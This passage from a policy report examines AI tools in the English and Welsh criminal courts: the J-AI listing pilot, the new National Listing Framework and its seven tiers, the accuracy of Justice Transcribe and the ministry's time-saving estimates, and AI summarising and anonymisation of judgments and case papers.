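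Only the last criterion on Sackman's list directly concerns the backlog. A pilot could meet the first by saving each listing officer an hour a day, without courts hearing any more trials. That saving would be welcome, but it wouldn't justify Lammy and Sackman's hopes. The number of trials heard per courtroom and the share of trials that are ineffective would be better tests. The list also omits any comparison between different groups of victims or defendants.

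Staff confidence in the tool is an awkward measure, because staff can have too much of it. A listing officer with hundreds of cases has little time to question each forecast, and may stop trying after a few weeks of good forecasts. The judges' principle that AI must assist human decisions and not replace them doesn't prevent this by itself, since the officer still formally makes the decision. HMCTS could test for overreliance by asking officers to write down their own estimates before they see the tool's, then checking how often they change their minds and whether they were right to.

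Two courts may also be too few to detect a realistic improvement. If a pilot court and a similar court without the tool each listed 200 trials, and 20% were ineffective at the first and 25% at the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. Comparing the same court before and after it adopted the tool wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because the government removed the cap on Crown Court sitting days for 2026/27 and the new listing rules followed in October. Any change in the pilot courts could be due to either.

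Sackman said the findings would inform decisions about wider use. If the project went ahead, HMCTS would design an evaluation to the government's social research standards and would expect to publish it. She made no such promise for the first stage. A disappointing pilot could therefore end without the public learning why, and if a later pilot's results were published, its success would be harder to judge without the earlier findings. When Lammy promoted court AI again in June, the Law Society called for the pilot to be thoroughly evaluated and the results published, Hyde reported.

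By then the ministry's language had become more tentative. On 9 June it said judges were "already planning to use" the tool, more than three months after Lammy and Sackman had said pilots were under way. Both statements could be true if listing officers had been trying out the tool without judges relying on it. On 17 July the Judiciary of England and Wales said judges were still exploring the use of AI in listing with HMCTS and reviewing digital listing tools more generally, including ways to standardise the systems courts already had.

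The government published its full response to Leveson on 12 October, after Alex Norris had replaced Lammy. It accepted the overwhelming majority of the 180 recommendations, at least in principle. In the Ministry of Justice's press release, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), video was the technology with a budget and planned pilots: £17.4 million for first hearings by link from police custody, in at least four police areas. The release doesn't mention the listing assistant or the national rollout that Lammy had promised "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeded. Hilborne (2026), in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market*, reported that ministers had accepted several recommendations on AI, and highlighted police evidence, prosecutors' decisions, translation and transcription.

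## What do the new national listing rules require?

Lammy's February plan had two main measures on listing, J-AI and a National Listing Framework written by judges. Only the framework has taken effect nationally. Since 1 October 2026, all criminal courts in England and Wales have had to prioritise cases by how much harm delay would do to the people involved and to the fairness of the proceedings.

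### Why courts had different rules

A Resident Judge is responsible for listing at each Crown Court centre. Over the years, these judges and their listing officers developed methods to suit their own buildings and workloads. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026), Lady Justice Yip, the Senior Presiding Judge, defends much of this flexibility but admits that courts sometimes handled similar cases differently only out of local habit. The terms "floater" and "backer", both used for trials without a guaranteed courtroom, also meant different things in different places. Liverpool had its own scheme for prioritising domestic abuse cases and short drugs trials, which appears in the Northern Circuit's *Consolidated Guidance Note* (2025).

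Earlier attempts to make listing consistent had little force. National guidelines took effect in April 1993 with senior judges' support, but the National Audit Office's *Administration of the Crown Court* pointed out that they could not be mandatory because listing is a judicial function. Leveson's earlier review, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Review of Efficiency in Criminal Proceedings* (2015), covered warned lists and floaters, and courts were still using both a decade later.

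In November 2025 the Court of Appeal dealt with a case whose first effective trial date came almost six years after the incident. According to CaseMine's legal commentary *R v PBN & Ors*, the court used the case to give guidance on the dangers of two-week warned lists when criminal advocates are scarce, and on who is responsible when listing goes wrong.

### Why the rules came from the Lady Chief Justice

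The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 makes the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, responsible for deploying judges and allocating work within the courts. She therefore issued the framework as a practice direction, which is part of the law on listing alongside the Criminal Procedure Rules. Judges would have been free to ignore further guidelines from ministers.

In late autumn 2025, before Lammy's speech, HMCTS set up a programme to support the listing framework, according to its *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026). A working group under Lord Justice Edis developed the rules, according to Solicitor News' *Judiciary introduces new Criminal Court listing framework to reduce delays* (2026). Carr published them on 6 July 2026 as the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), and the judges added an overview and six guidance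 notes in September. The direction replaced the previous national listing provisions and any local practices or guidance.

Leveson had recommended common terms, common principles and a definitive list of priority factors, each with an "objective weighting", in a form that would be easy to turn into a digital tool. In their July response to him, the Judiciary of England and Wales offered the framework as their answer, but it has no weights. It has six primary factors:

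- the seriousness of the offence
- whether a defendant is in custody
- whether anyone involved is a child, vulnerable or in need of special arrangements
- the likely effect of delay on people's safety, wellbeing or recovery
- the likely effect of delay on the evidence
- anything else that would make delay more harmful.

Efficient use of courtrooms and the availability of lawyers are secondary factors. The listed factors have no weights, which makes the list hard to turn into software. A programmer would have to decide how much worse six more months of waiting would be for a frightened witness than for a prisoner awaiting trial, and the judges have kept that decision for themselves.

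### The seven tiers

The judge puts each Crown Court trial into one of seven tiers at the plea and trial preparation hearing. Lay witnesses here are members of the public, not police officers or experts.

| Tier | Which cases | Usual trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death; cases where someone is so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Evidence depends on lay witnesses' memories; delay seriously threatens the evidence or someone's ability to take part; a witness will probably travel from abroad; experts disagree on something significant; or the trial will take more than five days | Fixed |
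| 3 | Other cases that need lay witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or otherwise suitable for a shorter trial | Flexible |
| 5 | Cases for a High Court judge | Fixed |
| 6 | Terrorism Cases List | Fixed |
| 7 | Economic Crime List | Fixed |

The last three tiers are separate lists and do not rank below Tier 4. For example, a murder case belongs in Tier 1 but moves to Tier 5 if a High Court judge will try it. Otherwise, a case that fits several tiers goes into the highest.

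Few offences have a fixed tier. A drugs case that rests on police evidence would normally be in Tier 4, but the same charge would be in Tier 2 if the trial needed six days. Whether the defendant is in custody doesn't determine the tier either, as Pump Court noted, though the court must still try to hold the trial within the custody time limit. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) advises lawyers to explain how delay would affect a particular person rather than rely on labels such as "vulnerable".

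The framework only partly prioritises rape cases, although New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026) reports Sackman as saying it would prioritise them. Sexual offences will ordinarily be in Tier 2, which normally brings a fixed date, but so will any ordinary trial of more than five days. A judge may not put a case in Tier 1 solely because it involves a sexual offence or because the offence traumatised the victim.

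The magistrates' courts apply the same principle without the tiers. Before each day's hearings, court staff, prosecutors, probation officers and any available defence lawyers should normally discuss which cases are ready.

### Fixed and flexible dates

A fixed date is a specific day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and courtroom free. With a flexible date, the court has only a reasonable expectation of fitting the trial in. Each court can choose to offer flexible dates as a named day, with the trial heard within a day or two and in the same week if the court doesn't reach it on that day. Or it can call the trial at any time in a period of up to a week, which is half the length of the warned lists in the Court of Appeal's case. Where practicable, it should give the parties an exact start date at least two weeks before that period begins.

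Judges can depart from the usual type of date, for instance to offer a much earlier trial. Before they postpone a trial that already has a date to make room for a case in a higher tier, they must weigh the effect of delay in both cases.

The new rules still allow overlisting, where courts list several trials for the same slot. Courts must tell the parties when they do this, identify in advance where possible which trial will go ahead, and keep wasted journeys to a minimum. They may no longer use the words "floater" and "backer".

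### The last four weeks

Four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes an Advance List of the trials it expects to hear. The following week, its staff hold a case progression meeting with prosecutors and the Witness Care Unit, which keeps in touch with prosecution witnesses. The court publishes a Firm List two weeks before the trial week. It publishes the Daily List the day before each hearing, in draft by noon and in final form by 3.30pm where practicable.

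The meeting is the most useful of these steps because people still have time to act on what they learn. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Case Progression Meetings* (2026), staff should check whether each trial is ready, whether its estimated length is still realistic and whether a complainant intends to withdraw. If a trial looks unlikely to go ahead, they tell the prosecutor, who decides whether to stand the witnesses down. Defence lawyers can send information but have no right to attend.

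Leveson had instead recommended national use of the Final Review Hearings that Liverpool Crown Court had piloted, subject to a robust evaluation. The judges pointed to the meetings and lists in response. A staff meeting saves a judge's time. But staff can't change a tier, take a trial off the list or order a late party to hand over evidence, so the difficult cases still have to go to a judge.

### A rape case and a burglary

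In a hypothetical rape case, the defendant is in custody and the trial depends largely on the complainant's account. The judge puts the case in Tier 2 and gives it a fixed date. It would go in Tier 1 only if delay were likely to have an exceptional effect, perhaps because the complainant was seriously ill. The court must not lower the case's priority just because the complainant's cross-examination has already been recorded.

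If staff notice three weeks before the trial that another case may overrun into the same courtroom, they must tell the Resident Judge, and the court must consider whether to hold a hearing. The court can keep the date if it is satisfied that it can fit the trial in within its estimated length or shortly afterwards. Moving a Tier 2 case to another court in the same circuit, or region, requires the approval of both Resident Judges, who must consider the complainant's journey as well as whether a courtroom is available. If the court still has no time for the trial on the day, a judge must hold a hearing and consider giving the case greater priority, so staff can't just send out a new date.

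In the invented burglary, the defendant is on bail and the police found the defendant's fingerprints in the house. The owner was away and will testify only that the defendant had no permission to be there. The case needs a lay witness, but little depends on their memory, so Tier 3 and a flexible date seem right. Listing staff can move the trial to another court in the circuit without asking a judge. If the court doesn't reach the trial in its allotted week, it should set a fixed date next time where practicable. The owner may therefore face one postponement before getting a firm date.

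The case might also come to court sooner than its tier suggests. A Resident Judge can set up a Short Trial Court for short cases that have a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and can list them early. A burglary in which the defendant seems likely to plead guilty might qualify.

Suppose instead that the owner met the burglar on the stairs and the defendant says it was someone else. The evidence now depends on a lay witness's memory, which points to Tier 2. But the direction also describes Tier 2 as for cases where delay is likely to have a "material adverse impact", and a case with a confident owner who remembers the burglar clearly might not fit that description. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) says that any one of the Tier 2 criteria is enough and that judges should not apply a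 separate test of adverse impact. Since most lay witnesses testify from memory, a literal reading would leave few cases in Tier 3. Two judges could reasonably disagree about which tier this burglary belongs in, and the tier would normally decide whether the owner got a fixed trial date.

Cases are now easier to move between circuits than when Leveson reviewed the courts. He recommended requiring only the agreement of the two Resident Judges, which is now the rule for most cases, including both of these. For trials of the most serious offences, such as murder, the Presiding Judges who oversee the two circuits and senior HMCTS managers must still agree.

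### What courts must record

The practice direction doesn't mention AI. In the overview, Yip writes that the framework does not reduce judges' decisions to "an administrative or automated process". But the direction lets the Senior Presiding Judge require lawyers to supply listing information as structured data, in standard fields that a computer can read. This data would help J-AI and the scheduling functions that HMCTS is developing.

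Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), a court should be able to identify each case's tier, type of date, estimated length, custody position, readiness and outcome, and why a trial was ineffective or the court didn't reach it. These records would help a forecasting tool, since a trial that failed for lack of a courtroom doesn't show whether the case was ready. The list doesn't include how long the trial actually took, which J-AI would also need. The Judiciary's *Guidance for Resident Judges* (2026) suggests monitoring the accuracy of estimates, so courts will need to record actual trial lengths somewhere.

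Staff must not change a judge's decision just so that the records match, or use management data to override it. If a tool's forecast conflicts with a judge's choice of tier, that choice stands unless a judge revises it.

### Reactions and consistency

Barristers had wanted better listing but also valued some local arrangements. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to Consultation on Criminal Courts Listing* (2025) began by praising the "excellent engagement" between listing officers and barristers' clerks in many areas. The guidance on case progression meetings is less favourable to informal contact, because nobody can audit it and it helps only those who know whom to call. Courts must now publish a way to send them information. This is fairer to lawyers from outside the area, though it could be slower than a phone call. In February, before the new rules existed, the Bar Council's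 *Leveson report* had welcomed Leveson's recommendations on listing.

Andrew Menary, the judge who led preparations for the rules, had issued Liverpool's local guidance in October 2025 as the city's Resident Judge. He was due to brief barristers' clerks before October, according to *The new Criminal Practice Direction on Listing* by the IBC, the clerks' professional body.

Courts will take time to become more alike in how they list cases. Each Crown Court centre has until April 2027 to submit a draft plan for applying the rules and until July to publish the final version. Existing trial dates stand unless there is a good reason to reconsider them, and older cases get a tier only when they next come before a judge. Some courts had already scheduled trials for 2030, so dates set under the old local methods could remain in place for years.

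Measuring consistency will be difficult too. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 3)* asks Presiding Judges to look for significant differences between courts in their use of tiers and dates, but rules out targets. That is sensible, because a court with many sexual offence cases should have more cases in Tier 2. For the same reason, the totals can't show whether judges are applying the same standard. A better test would be to give judges at several courts the same case papers and compare the tiers they choose.

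## Does AI transcription save time, and is it accurate enough for court?

Justice Transcribe, the ministry's transcription tool, has spread much faster than J-AI. Probation officers had used it to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings by mid-September 2026, and immigration judges now take notes with a version of it. But ministers estimate the hours it has saved by multiplying the number of meetings by an assumed time saving for each, and they have praised its accuracy in court without giving an error rate.

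### From sound to summary

The tool uses speech recognition to turn a recording into text and language software to draft a note from that text, according to the government page *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*. In autumn 2026 the ministry had not finished the tool's transparency record, but most tools of this kind work similarly.

The software cuts the recording into fractions of a second. A neural network, trained on many hours of speech transcribed by people, then works out which words most probably produced the sounds. It also uses the surrounding words, which helps it tell "their" from "there" but can lead it to turn a mumble into a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. To separate the speakers, the software groups stretches of audio with similar voices and labels them Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and so on. A language model then writes a draft from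 the labelled text, with instructions about the kind of note to produce.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. If two people talk at once, the transcript may have every word right but put some under the wrong name. In cross-examination, the barrister often puts the whole allegation in the question ("You hit him first, didn't you?") and the witness may answer with one word, so a wrong label can make the barrister's accusation look like the witness's confession. The summary leaves out most of the conversation, and readers are less likely to notice a missing sentence than a misspelt name.

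How much this matters depends on who will read the text. A probation officer who was in the meeting uses the note as a reminder and can correct it from memory. Appeal judges were not at the trial and may have to decide from the transcript whether it was fair. The Irish courts make this distinction with their DAR AI Assistant, which helps judges and staff find a passage in hours of recordings. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), the Irish Courts Service does not intend the tool to replace official transcripts, and will tell users to check anything they rely on against the audio.

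### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording carefully, and the tester compares the software's version with theirs. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, distinguishes three types of error: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The rate is their total divided by the number of words actually spoken:

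word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a witness says, "Well, um, I didn't see him holding the knife then." One tool leaves out "well" and "um", two of the ten words, so its error rate is 20%. Another keeps both but writes "did" for "didn't", so its error rate is only 10%, even though it has reversed the evidence. The error rate also doesn't measure whether words are matched to the right speaker, so a transcript that gives the barrister's words to the witness can have an error rate of zero.

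Commercial suppliers of Crown Court transcripts must reach 99.5% accuracy, according to Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition software. If the contracts measure accuracy word by word, that allows one error in every 200 words. A transcript of a 200-word answer could therefore meet the standard even if it recorded "didn't" as "did".

The Irish test is the closest published comparison. Testers ran recordings from courthouses around the country through the tool and manually checked more than 30,000 words. They found 585 errors, which the Courts Service reported as a rate of 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words would be just under 2%. At about 150 words a minute, a five-hour court day contains roughly 45,000 words, so a 2.2% error rate would mean about 1,000 mistakes in that day's transcript. The Crown Court standard would allow 225. The Irish tool's accuracy is good enough for finding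 a passage, but well short of what an official transcript needs.

However, a contract standard doesn't prove that human transcribers meet it. The fairest test would be to have the software and the current suppliers transcribe the same recordings, then have someone check both sets of transcripts against the audio and keep a separate count of errors that change the meaning.

### Ten minutes a meeting

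In his February speech, Lammy cited 150,000 probation meetings and 25,000 hours saved. The Ministry of Justice published the calculation the same day in *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). It took the number of meetings from the software's usage records and multiplied it by ten minutes. The Probation Service's workforce team had advised "as a broad operational assumption" that the tool might save around that much time per meeting. The ministry has used the same assumption in every update.

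| Period from 7 October 2025 to | Meetings summarised | Hours saved, as published | Minutes per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 2 June 2026 | Over 800,000 | 133,333 | 10 |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 1.2 million | 200,000 | 10 |
| 14 September 2026 | Over 1.5 million | None | – |

The meeting counts are good evidence that staff use the tool. The hours saved are not further evidence, because the total would rise with the number of meetings whatever the true saving was. Over 1.2 million meetings, a saving of two minutes each would total 40,000 hours, and 20 minutes each would total 400,000. The Ministry of Justice calls its total "illustrative" and warns that it takes no account of the length or type of meeting, how staff use the tool, or the quality of the summaries. The ministry's July edition also gives the 200,000 hours twice, once for meetings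 summarised and once for meetings transcribed. These are almost certainly the same hours, so adding them together would count them twice.

Other statements have not always included this caution. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry separately reported that the tool had saved more than 160,000 hours over a million uses, which works out to about the same ten minutes per use.

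The ministry also forecasts a saving of around 450,000 hours a year. In the June edition, the Ministry of Justice said this was an estimate modelled on assumptions about take-up, time saved per meeting and the number of meetings. Computer Weekly reported it as 18,750 "calendar days", which counts 24 hours to a day. At seven and a half hours to a working day, it is 60,000 days, or about one working week a year for each of the roughly 12,000 probation officers who have the tool. That is a believable saving, and a useful one if it is real.

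Some evidence comes from staff. The first pilots took place in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales in 2025. The Justice AI Unit's *Speech AI* reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a rating of 4.5 out of 5, but doesn't give the number of officers or explain how the team measured their time. One officer described finishing, for the first time, a day of ten appointments with all the notes done. By June 2026 users had submitted over 63,000 in-app reviews, with an average of 4.7 stars. Officers chose whether to leave a review, and the ministry warns against treating the ratings as representative, but a tool that regularly made their work harder would be unlikely to score so well.

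The reported reduction in note-taking has since fallen from 75% to 50%. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) cites the lower figure from the ministry. Pilots often attract keen users, so a smaller effect after a national rollout would not be surprising. A 50% cut would fit the ten-minute assumption if notes used to take about 20 minutes a meeting. But it is unclear whether either percentage accounts for the time officers spend checking the draft.

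In a paper commissioned by HM Inspectorate of Probation, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that checking the output can cancel out some of the time saved, or that the work may move to someone else. When Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to write witness statements, the officers taking the statements saved time, but the police disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service had more work because they had to disclose every version the software had produced. Criminal courts could face a similar problem, since lawyers may demand to see any draft that differs from the final record. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also question the assumption that less note-taking improves relationships with people on probation, since taking notes by hand may be part of how some officers listen.

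The National Audit Office published a case study of the tool on 14 October. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the case study repeated the forecast of 450,000 hours and found that staff reported spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging better with the people they supervised. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* is a practical guide for other public bodies that covers how the ministry tested and introduced the tool. The auditors' interest gives the project some credibility, but the 450,000 hours is still a forecast rather than a measurement.

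The 2025 pilots were a good opportunity to measure the saving, because officers in most of England did not yet have the tool. The ministry could have compared how long similar officers with and without it spent writing and correcting notes after similar meetings. It gave the tool to every probation officer between February and March 2026, so a fair comparison would now be harder to arrange.

### Judges' notes in immigration cases

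When an MP asked what estimate the ministry had made of the time that AI transcription of court hearings would save, Sackman replied on 9 March 2026 that it had not published one. She added that the main reason for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open. That is a good aim, but it is different from reducing the backlog, which Lammy was discussing when he promoted the technology two weeks earlier.

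The most advanced use in court is in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal that hears appeals against immigration and asylum decisions. Its judges have to write reasoned decisions, so they need a good record of what each witness said. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, by the ministry's Justice AI Unit, describes a tool that transcribes the evidence and arguments live, then turns them into structured notes and hearing documents. A judge who no longer has to write everything down can watch the witness more closely. Hearings might also go a little faster, since advocates often ask witnesses to slow down so that the judge can take notes.

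HMCTS finished its first tests there in early 2025. In January 2026, Sackman told Parliament that they had shown "strong accuracy" and potential efficiency gains, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026). The Justice AI Unit later reported less manual note-taking and faster preparation of decisions. Neither gave an error rate, the number of hearings, or how long judges took to write decisions with and without the tool. In June 2026 the ministry still described the project as a trial. By the autumn it had introduced the tool, now called Judicial Transcribe, across the whole chamber, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

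Asylum appeals are a demanding place to start because judges often decide whether to believe someone by comparing what they said at different times, and a transcription error can create a false contradiction. If an appellant says they left home "before" their brother's arrest and the note says "after", the judge may later think they changed their story. Many appellants also speak through an interpreter, so the tool has to handle two languages in turn and label the interpreter's "I" as the appellant's evidence. If it transcribes only the English, the note won't show an interpreter's mistake. Neither minister nor the AI team has given separate results for interpreted hearings, so "strong accuracy" could be an average of easy and difficult hearings.

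None of this work affects the Crown Court backlog directly, because the chamber doesn't hear criminal cases. A newer pilot is more relevant to it. Probation staff interview some offenders before sentencing and write a report for the judge. The tool drafts notes of the interview, which the officer corrects and uses with other information to write the report. The ministry plans to examine whether this makes the reports quicker, better and more consistent, and whether they contribute to better-informed sentences. An error in the notes could affect someone's sentence, for example by making the offender sound less sorry than they were.

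### Transcripts of Crown Court hearings

On 14 April the ministry announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could produce Crown Court transcripts accurately enough, and faster and more cheaply than the outside companies that make them now. The ministry said in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* that victims had paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds to find out exactly what was said in court. When it announced the study, the ministry didn't name the courts taking part or give the number of hearings or the error rate that would count as a pass. HMCTS is leading the research but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December, and the ministry's progress page from the autumn doesn't mention the study.

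From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will be able to request the judge's sentencing remarks for free, whether or not the AI works. These remarks explain the sentence and usually summarise the crime, but they don't include the witnesses' evidence or the lawyers' arguments. After an acquittal there are no sentencing remarks, so a victim who wants to understand why the jury had doubts would still need to pay for a transcript of the trial, unless the ministry extends the offer.

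Sentencing remarks, which are the free part, are probably also the easiest to transcribe. The judge is the only speaker for most of them, is used to talking in court, and often reads from a prepared text. A trial has frightened witnesses, interruptions and people talking away from the microphone. If AI transcribes sentencing remarks accurately in the study, that would support using it for the free transcripts but would be little evidence of its accuracy on cross-examination. The study should therefore report results for the two separately.

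Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, welcomed the study in *Victims Commissioner welcomes AI court transcripts pilot*. She said transcripts help victims and families understand what happened and recover, and she also asked for sentences to be explained clearly when they are passed. Charlotte Schreurs, founder of the Open Justice For All campaign, saw transcripts as a way to hold the courts to account too. That would require access for journalists, researchers and the public as well as victims.

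The Law Gazette pointed out that the ministry has not settled who counts as "others who need them" for free transcripts, which would be valuable to companies developing AI. The newspaper also understood that the commercial transcription contracts were due for renewal in 2027, so the ministry will need the study's results by then to decide how much human transcription to buy.

Wider access makes accuracy more important, because a member of the public can't compare the text with their memory of the hearing. A court in Virginia had begun giving uncertified transcripts, for information only, to parties who needed them. In May 2026, the judge in a child custody trial refused to give one to an independent writer because of transcription errors, according to Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*. If people corrected the drafts before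 release, the ministry could avoid choosing between withholding transcripts and releasing ones with errors, but it would save less money.

### Invented words, accents and missing audio

The best evidence on what goes wrong with AI transcription comes from social work, where councils adopted similar tools early. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. In one case, an AI summary recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

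Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, wrote for the institute that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people, but warned of serious consequences if nobody reviewed the results properly. The study also found that social workers took full responsibility for the notes but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what checking involved. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* describes many parallels with probation, where a busy professional also holds a private conversation and the record may later influence a court.

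Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal charity, says the invented text is a side effect of using language models, which developers add partly to fill gaps where the audio is poor or silent. This makes the output more readable but also more likely to include things nobody said. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports her warning that some tools used by social workers also delete the recording within 30 days as standard. If a parent then tells a family court "I didn't say that", the judge has no recording to check. Lefley also worries that people could falsely dispute an accurate note once they know the audio has gone.

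Researchers have also found that automatic transcripts tend to be less accurate for non-native speakers and people with regional accents. In the Irish test, poor audio caused more trouble than accents did. That is somewhat reassuring, but a low overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a minority of speakers. If 90% of the words came from speakers with a 1.5% error rate and the other 10% from speakers with an 8.5% rate, the overall rate would still be 2.2%. HMCTS could publish its Crown Court results by accent and first language to show whether this happens. It may also have to fix some equipment first. Leveson had heard that some courts lacked reliable microphones, and the University of Melbourne lists microphone quality and distance from the speaker among the things that affect accuracy.

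The ministry's main safeguard is human review, which works best when the reviewer was in the room, checks the text soon afterwards and has time to read it properly. The officer with ten appointments in a day had the most to gain from the tool but probably the least time to check it. Reviewers are also less likely to notice an error in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one, and language models write fluently. Sackman promised in January, and again in March, that HMCTS would set up ways to identify, challenge and correct errors in transcripts of criminal cases before expanding their use. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) concluded in July that the use of AI in the justice system was well ahead of independent evidence about its effects on people.

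Keeping the audio would make those checks much more useful. When the ministry announced the Crown Court study, Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, asked for recordings to be kept and for the research to cover fairness, confidentiality and staff training, according to New Law Journal. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original recording when they use AI to transcribe it. The Crown Court could do this more easily than most services because it already records its hearings. A lawyer who doubts a word in a transcript could ask the court to listen to a few seconds of audio, but someone would first have to notice the error.

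## What would AI do with judgments and case papers?

Lammy and Leveson also wanted AI to work on documents. Their plans cover four separate tasks: summarising a judgment that a court has already given, removing names from documents, summarising evidence for someone managing a case, and researching the law. News reports often treated these as a single tool.

| Task | Who would use it | When | What an error could do | Position |
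|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a judgment | District judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts | After the decision | Misstate the reasons or the order | Pilot under way in February 2026 |
| Removing names | Judges and court staff | Before a document is published or shared | Reveal who a victim or child is | No pilot mentioned in February; still exploratory in July |
| Summarising evidence | Court staff, judges and prosecutors | Before trial | Hide a fact that affects how the case should run | Recommended by Leveson |
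| Legal research and case analysis | Lawyers, court staff and perhaps judges | Any stage | Lead someone to rely on the wrong law | Crown Court assistants not yet developed in June 2026 |

Only the first had a pilot under way when ministers announced it.

### Judgments in the magistrates' courts

In his one sentence about the pilot in February's speech, Lammy said that AI was transcribing material and summarising judgments for district judges and legal advisers, the lawyers who advise lay magistrates. The aim was to speed up cases. He didn't name the courts or give any results. The ministry's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*, mentioned only "summarising judgments", which could easily be taken to mean judgments in every court.

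Summarising a judge's reasons is one of the safer uses of AI, because the judge can check the summary while the reasons are fresh in memory. That check is still necessary, because if a judge bans a defendant from contacting a former partner and from entering her street, and the summary records only the first condition, the police may not know about the second. The pilot can't reduce the Crown Court backlog directly, but time saved in the magistrates' courts would matter more if they had to take on more cases, as Lammy wanted.

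Some judges already use general-purpose AI for similar work. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a tax tribunal judge who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents. In September 2025 that judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm such use in a reported decision. Lord Justice Birss, the judges' lead on AI, has used Copilot to look for inconsistencies in draft judgments. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check. If Copilot misses an inconsistency, the judge is no worse off than without it, provided the judge still reads the draft carefully.

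### Removing names

Courts must hide some people's identities before publishing or sharing documents. Complainants in sexual offence cases, for example, have a legal right to lifelong anonymity. In February the ministry promised to use AI to anonymise material "across the court system", but in July Sargeant still classed HMCTS's anonymisation tool as exploratory and found no published evaluation of it.

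An ordinary word search can find most uses of a known name, but misspellings, nicknames and initials are harder to catch. The hardest problem is "jigsaw identification", where details that are harmless alone identify someone when combined. A judgment might call a witness "A" but mention that she teaches at the village school and has twin sons. Birss told an audience that judges were using AI to spot combinations like this that they might have missed.

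Small error rates matter because a single missed reference can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a document mentions a complainant 40 times and a tool catches each mention 99% of the time. If the misses are independent, the tool has about a one in three chance of missing at least one. Nobody can reliably withdraw a name once it has been online, so a person should check the document before publication. Removing too much does less harm, but it can make a judgment impossible to follow.

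Leveson recommended ending the current requirement that police redact material before sharing it with prosecutors for a charging decision. That would probably save the police more time than a better redaction tool would, and it would avoid the risk of a tool missing a name.

### Witness statements and other case papers

Leveson's ideas for case papers are closer to the causes of delay, but reports differed about who would read the AI summaries he proposed. According to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026), Leveson suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions, which judges often make. The Independent described court officials using AI to review the statements. Szaniszlo, in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, quotes a recommendation to summarise the initial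 details of the prosecution case, which prosecutors provide for the first hearing, to help court staff in "their preliminary reviewing roles".

These versions are compatible. Staff could read a summary and then advise the judge, but the judge would be two steps away from the evidence. Leveson wanted AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", which is hard to apply when a summary is needed because nobody has time to read the original.

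Case management means deciding which witnesses have to attend, how long the trial will take and what the two sides disagree about. A witness might say she is sure the burglar was the defendant, but also that it was dark and she wasn't wearing her glasses. A summary that reads "witness identifies defendant" would be accurate but incomplete. The court might not realise that her eyesight will be the main issue at the trial, and might allow too little time for it. It might also put the case in the wrong tier under the new listing rules.

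Leveson also recommended AI for prosecutors. It could look for gaps in a case file, such as a missing document, which is fairly safe because someone can check for the document. Summarising disclosure schedules, which list the material that investigators hold but don't plan to use as evidence, is riskier. One item among thousands may help the defence, and if a summary leaves it out, the defence may never know to ask for it. Leveson would let defence lawyers propose search terms, which helps if they can guess what to look for.

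CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, warned that using AI for disclosure schedules, witness statements and case file summaries without proper safeguards could cause "grave miscarriages of justice" (*CILEX raises concerns over court reforms*, Solicitors Journal).

The people in a case may object to an AI summary even if it is good. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”* reported research in which 58% of people agreed that a tribunal hearing without AI was fair, compared with 22% when AI summarised the documents for the judge. The share who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 33% to 7.5%. The cases were imagined, and someone who has waited four years for a trial might accept an AI summary if it brought the date forward. But the drop is large for a use that ministers present as routine administration.

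### AI legal assistants for the Crown Court

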